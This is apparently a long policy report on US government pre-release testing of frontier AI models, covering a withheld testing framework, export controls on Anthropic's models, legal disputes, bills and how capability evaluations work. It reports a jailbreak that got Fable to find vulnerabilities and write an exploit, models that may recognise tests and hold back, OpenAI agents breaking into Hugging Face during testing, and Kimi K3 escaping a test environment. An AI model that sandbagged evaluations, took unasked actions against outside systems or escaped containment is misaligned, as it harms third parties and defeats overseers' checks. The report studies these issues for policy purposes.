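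The latest disclosure is a letter of 30 October, in which the National Cyber Director's office withheld everything that remained. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. A small outlet went through the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 30 records and 60 pages:

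| Record | Pages | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The framework is only seven pages long, so the attendees who thought it gave little guidance may well have been right. The messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the framework's date and one day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

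The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so developers apparently propose their own customers and officials then approve them. If so, an organisation that wants early access needs a commercial relationship with a developer before the government will consider it.

The only document the government offered on legal authority was the draft order, written three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. It said the draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The index lists no document that sets out terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

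Some of the exemptions are hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. The government relies partly on the national security exemption for the framework, arguing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". That exemption protects properly classified information, but in August the official spoke as though the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it afterwards, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

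The government also cites an exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, had anticipated this kind of argument, telling Mitchell that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". Hammond's argument is stronger if the framework was final on 31 July, as the White House said, than if it was still a draft, as some of the companies thought. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

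### Who should see the rules?

There is a good case for classifying the benchmark. A hacking test contains targets and techniques, so one written by an intelligence agency could reveal to adversaries which methods the agency knows. A developer that had seen the tasks could also train a model to do well on them, or to score just under the threshold. Critics of the secrecy accept much of this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

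Keeping the threshold secret is harder to judge. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, points to export controls. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would like developers to be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review a model.

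The comparison is limited because anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but measuring a model's hacking ability requires a test, and a published score means little without that test. De Mooy suggests a public first screen based on computing power or broad capabilities, followed by the classified tests. This would give developers some warning, but it would sometimes flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

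The case for keeping the procedures secret looks weak. It is difficult to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing when the 30 days start or how a developer can dispute a finding. The document may change, but the government could publish the revisions. The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because a list could show thieves where to find a powerful model. But Anthropic itself named its launch partners for Mythos, and publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal less than publishing their names.

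Secrecy creates problems for people outside the scheme. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen and that companies left out cannot find out why. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but independent evaluators working on that failure can't tell whether the government tests for it. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

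The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The director's duty to consult other officials helps a little, but the order does not require them to agree. The NSA also wants these models for its own work, and a designation leads to a request for access, so the agency has some reason to set the threshold low. A shortage of testers could give it a reason to set the threshold high. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which pressure has more influence.

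### Proposals to repair the scheme

The Federation's proposal, published on 9 October, would have the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for government use.

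The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a power grid operator, for example, could see whether it qualified and why.

The Federation acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. The time may be harder to manage, since a week of checking would use up nearly a quarter of the 30-day window, or make developers wait longer if it took place outside the window. The centres' independence is also limited. They have no stake in the developers' success, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might be reluctant to contradict an important client. Having them check the benchmark once and later spot-check individual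 decisions would reduce the delay, but they would still be assessing the work of a client.

De Mooy's proposals focus on procedure. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would choose from a short list of outcomes, from approval to restriction, and give written reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

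The default of release adds nothing formally, because the order gives officials no power to hold a model back. But it could limit informal pressure, since a company that had waited the full period could launch without wondering whether it needed further approval from the White House. The risk is that a dangerous model might be released because the testers were slow, though officials could still use their other legal powers in an emergency.

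The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. The president would get a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The government would have more formal power than under the order, but there would be more checks on how it uses that power. Passing a law would also take much longer than the other proposed changes. The White House could publish the framework immediately, but a dependable right to challenge a decision in court would probably need an act of Congress.

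## Can a developer refuse?

A developer can legally refuse to have a model tested under Executive Order 14409. But the government has other legal powers over AI companies, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer thinking of refusing now has to consider how officials might respond.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden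 abilities.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick didn't explain the security concern in detail. The trigger was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). The administration says Anthropic then failed to respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that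 the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the danger look small. When the company tried the same tasks on less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This counts against Kessler's account, although Anthropic is not neutral and doesn't give the date of CAISI's tests. Officials had good reason to worry when they heard that someone had got past the safeguards on such a capable model. But they could have compared its answers with those of older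 models fairly quickly, and it isn't clear that anyone in government did so before Lutnick sent the letter.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls mostly apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. They also apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can privately notify a single company that it needs a licence by sending an "is-informed" letter, as lawyers call it. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter doesn't require their approval, and that the letter to Anthropic had no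 interagency review.

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give concern about this risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

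It is also doubtful that a user receives an export. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but not the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now.

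The department could answer that access lets foreign rivals "distil" a model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled form, which is laborious but possible. The regulations still exclude compiled code from deemed exports. The comparison weakens the department's case over ordinary users, but not over Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably counts as releasing technology.

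### The terms of return

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

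Lutnick attached conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

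Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards. It would supply staff and computing power for the tests as well. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic might have offered the rest anyway. But it negotiated while its best models were off the market, so it is hard to call the result voluntary. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

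### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asked the company to give the model only to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. In April, officials had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, but some companies were already using that model.

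OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In practice, OpenAI sent in names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had accepted the request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also linked the phased release to its uncertainty about how people might use the model, although GPT-5.6 had not reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The model fell short of that threshold because it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. Altman's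 post on X that day weakens the safety explanation, because he wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one.

CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. A White House official rejected that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

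This is probably right as a statement of law. But when OpenAI received the request, both of Anthropic's new models were still switched off. Most companies in that position would wait for some sign of approval, whether or not the law required it.

Less is known about later models. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's promises in June suggest that officials saw the models first, but this isn't confirmed. The withheld messages about trusted partners run to 17 September, so officials were still vetting some developers' customers more than two months after GPT-5.6 became public. Without a public list of reviewed models, outsiders can't tell whether officials cleared a model or never examined it.

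### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration now acts like a licensing authority, determining the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together did. In his view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI would certainly have noticed it.

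Others reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation post of 26 June called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and its author claimed to have predicted this when Trump signed the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published before OpenAI's limited release, is more cautious. It argues that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know they could face legal and financial consequences.

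The best evidence for this view is an answer Kessler gave at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that taking part is voluntary.

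Anthropic's case is weaker evidence than Conner suggests. The company had let the government examine Fable before the launch, and lost access anyway because of a reported jailbreak and, allegedly, a poor response to it. This shows that cooperation doesn't protect a developer, but not what happens to one that refuses. OpenAI didn't refuse either, so neither case is direct evidence of whether testing is voluntary.

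Some also think the government was right to act, whatever one calls it. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If that comparison is even roughly right, it would be strange for the government to have no means of stopping a release. David Sacks disagreed, warning that restricting access to the best American models endangered Trump's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

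"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, but the system is less orderly than the word suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria, and Lutnick kept the power to reverse his decision, whereas a licence applicant would normally know the criteria and receive a decision it could rely on. But a developer willing to take the risk can still launch without asking, which a true licensing law would forbid.

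### What the order caused, and what export law caused

Trump's June order did not cause the Fable shutdown. Lutnick relied on export law and could have sent the same letter without the order. The agencies didn't finish the testing framework until about a month after Fable came back.

The order had more to do with the limited release of GPT-5.6. The White House offices made their request while the administration was building the testing framework, and the small group of approved partners closely resembles the one in the order. But the order gave officials no way to enforce the request. If OpenAI felt it had no real choice, the export controls on Anthropic were the more likely reason.

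Publishing the framework would tell developers what the testing involves, but it wouldn't prevent another surprise letter from the Commerce Department. If Congress or a court limited the department's power over remote access, the testing scheme could continue unchanged, and developers would have less to fear from declining to take part.

Officials may have a more direct way to compel testing. De Mooy points out that they could invoke the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting requirement for developers, to make companies hand over their models. The Trump administration has already threatened to use that law against Anthropic in a dispute about military contracts.

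### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

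Anthropic still refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations.

Anthropic won the first case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the supply chain statute. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The judge was unconvinced by the claim that officials could not trust Anthropic, partly because they had kept negotiating with the company and were discussing work with it on Mythos.

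A month later Anthropic lost the second case, a ruling that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

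The dispute was about contract terms, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company for declining a test. But it shows other developers how far this administration may go when a company turns it down. Some people wondered whether the feud had influenced the export controls in June, but the administration's allies denied that it had.

### What a developer could argue in court

A developer that complies with an informal request would have little to challenge, because the government has not ordered it to do anything. An export control letter would be easier to challenge. The developer could argue that remote access is not an export and that the Commerce Department therefore exceeded its powers. The argument looks strong, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies. The developer would probably have to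 show that the department had acted wholly outside the statute or had violated the Constitution.

The San Francisco ruling suggests two constitutional claims. One is retaliation for protected speech, which Anthropic could prove because officials had openly attacked its views. A developer that received an unexplained letter would usually have much less evidence of motive. The other is lack of due process, meaning the government acted without first giving notice and a chance to respond. The department could answer that it had to move quickly because the model was already in public use. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, and the appeals court's September decision shows that this deference can be enough for the government to win.

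A customer has already challenged the directive in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, used Fable in its product and sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also cited the protection that sanctions law gives to "informational materials". The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate reason for the suit.

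Suing is also slow. Anthropic waited six months for its final judgment against the Pentagon, whereas it got Fable back in 19 days by negotiating. A court can suspend a government action while a case continues, but a company with a new model to sell will often prefer a deal to a lawsuit, even if it expects to win.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by deciding when the government may test or restrict a model. Members have proposed several ways to do so:

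- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft published on 4 June, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call for *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
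- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier models, in the view of Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act is, for Conner, another early attempt to deal with the problems that the administration's actions have raised.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to controlled technology. It would therefore repair the weakest part of the legal case for the letter to Anthropic, and make a similar letter harder to challenge.

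House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require developers to publish information, report incidents and accept outside audits. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation.

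Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Supporters of any bill that has not passed by then will have to reintroduce it. The new majority may be more willing to hold the hearings that Conner wants, but a law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Such a law would take away some of his present freedom to act case by case. Developers might lose their formal right to refuse testing, but they could gain published criteria and a way to appeal.

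## What do the American tests measure, and what can they miss?

The published American tests measure how well a model performs set tasks, mostly in hacking, programming and science, with fixed limits on its tools and effort. They are fairly good for comparing models but weaker evidence that a model is safe, because testers may not draw out its full ability and it may behave differently outside the test. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has described its methods in detail, but the NSA's benchmark is classified and may work differently.

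### How a capability test works

Testers begin by choosing tasks with results they can check. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code an attacker likes. Because the model is told where the flaw is, the test doesn't show whether it could have found the flaw itself, which was one of the two abilities that alarmed officials about Mythos.

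A model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and try something else. They also limit how much it can do on each task. CAISI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task, and about a million tokens (short chunks of text) for each puzzle in a separate set of hacking tests.

CAISI switched off the input and output filters on the American models in the comparison. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so even these scores may be somewhat too low.

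A raw score means little without a comparison. Testers can compare a model with human experts, usually by how long the task would take a person, or with earlier models. To combine many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

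CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

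A single score can't show how models differ across skills. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles, 71 percent to 66, but lost on ExploitBench, 41 percent to 57. Which model looks more dangerous depends on the test, so a threshold based on one test could flag a different model than a threshold based on the other.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven.

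Suppose one model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and another in 60 percent, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the model's success rate.

| Attempts | Model that succeeds 10% of the time | Model that succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99% |
| 30 | 96% | over 99% |

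A tester who tried the weaker model once would probably report that it couldn't do the task, but an attacker who tried 30 times would almost certainly succeed. Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, since one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

How much repeated attempts help a real attacker depends on the setting. Someone writing an exploit for software they have a copy of can retry in private as often as their budget allows, but someone breaking into a company's network may set off an alarm on the first try. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts, and a way in that its designers had deliberately included. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access.

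### The published record

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart first published results from pre-release tests in late 2024, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's list of updates includes no later report devoted to an unreleased American model. Public evaluations since then have mainly covered Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

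CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. A further evaluation that December (NIST, 2025) included a measure of how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 shows why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, having committed itself to the set in advance, and put the lag at about eight months. The difference was largest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, a private set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote itself. The GLM-5.2 assessment in July found a similar pattern:

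| Test (percent score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| ExploitBench | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 points behind on PortBench, the private one. The gap may be smaller on the public test because developers trained on its tasks, on purpose or by accident, or PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weak ones. On hacking, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and the British AI Security Institute got a similar result on its own narrow tasks.

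The safeguard results for GLM-5.2 depended heavily on how testers worded their requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve much the same work without the malicious wording. Testing only openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much better than they were.

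Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but couldn't use any of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so with 20 of the flaws, on average. The two institutes published these findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders a little warning.

### Has CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations?

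The figure comes from NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* notes. Outsiders can't check it because NIST had published only a handful of evaluations by then, and it hasn't listed the rest or explained whether an "evaluation" means a full review or a single set of tests.

The number is plausible, because CAISI had been working with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, but it gives little indication of whether the tests changed anything. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or through classified channels.

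### The pause in June 2026

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the June order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The Journal expected CAISI to go on testing models internally, and two of Transformer's sources later said it had. Some officials complained that the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

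The White House has not published the instruction, and its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) responded to the report with a letter to Cairncross on 26 June, asking him to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

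CAISI resumed publishing reports within six weeks. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). The Kimi K3 results followed a week later, and NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. All three models are Chinese. This may be because CAISI is still limited in what it can publish about American models, but it had published little about unreleased ones before June either.

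Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had also stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which Trump had told it to study in his AI Action Plan. The June instruction is probably not the original cause, because the DeepSeek report of 1 May had already left the subject out.

### Why a score can be too low

Testers can fail to draw out a model's full ability, which they call under-elicitation. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on school mathematics competitions, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. If formatting matters that much in mathematics, testers could easily underestimate a model on a 20-hour hacking task, which involves many more choices they could get wrong. CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench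 also vary, from 21 percent in one July report to 24 percent in the other.

Good elicitation takes time. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment about three weeks after the model's release. The assessment covered nine capability tests, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. The Kimi K3 assessment came out one week after release and used ExploitBench and the simulated network. Its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error. The institutes attributed the narrower selection of tests to how Moonshot hosted the model, but a short deadline would have a similar effect. The 30 days in the American order are a maximum, and British and private testers have sometimes had less than a week.

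A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then holds back, its capability score will be too low, and if it behaves unusually well, testers will trust it too much. Giving the model more attempts may not fix this, because it may do the same thing every time. Testers can make their tasks more realistic or check the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but neither method can rule out the problem.

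### What changes after the test, and what it never covered

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. Fable 5, for example, returned in July with a new filter that its pre-launch testers had never seen. That change made the model safer, but a developer could also loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless requests. The problem is worse with open weights, because anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as the least that an attacker could get from the model.

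The June order covers only hacking. CAISI's work is broader, but its published biology test checks whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would do badly on the test, even though those instructions would be little help to a terrorist.

The more useful measure is "uplift", or how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring this on 24 November, with comments open until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, several federal agencies' current term for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated this autumn, links the change to an executive order of 29 September.) The government has tested models since 2024,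 so this guidance comes rather late, but measuring uplift requires experiments with people, which are slower and more expensive than automated tests and hard to fit into 30 days.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on its agents with some of their safeguards loosened, and the agents broke into Hugging Face. The harm to an outside company therefore came before release. A better hacking benchmark might not have predicted the attack, because a benchmark measures whether agents can break into a system when asked, and nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face.

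The incident also shows that testers face a trade-off, because they need to reduce safeguards to see what a model can do, but this makes an escape more dangerous. Khanna reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August, so the problem isn't confined to one developer.

In October, CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach the operator's limits. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, be able to shut it down, check that the agents are properly contained before restarting them, and notify the government. The practices are aimed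 especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, according to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026). The June order is weakest on those models, though developers can ignore these practices too.

### What a good result would justify

If a new model scores below existing ones on ExploitBench and fails all ten attempts at the simulated network, officials could conclude that it is unlikely to give attackers much they don't already have, at least with similar tools and spending. They would have less reason to delay partners' access to it or to warn banks and hospitals. But they couldn't rule out that the model can carry out the attack, because one that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

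The result would also not cover biological weapons, how the model behaves when left to work alone, or later versions. If the developer planned to publish the weights, officials would need a wider margin of safety, since other people could then improve the model.

A more common case will be a model that scores very high but has strong safeguards. Whether to release it depends on whether the safeguards hold, and a test can show only that particular testers failed to break them in the time they had. Releasing such a model to a small group first can still make sense, because the developer can watch how people use it and fix what the testers missed. A high score also doesn't prove that release would cause harm. Well-defended networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, and defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own systems.

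### Are the agencies equipped for this?

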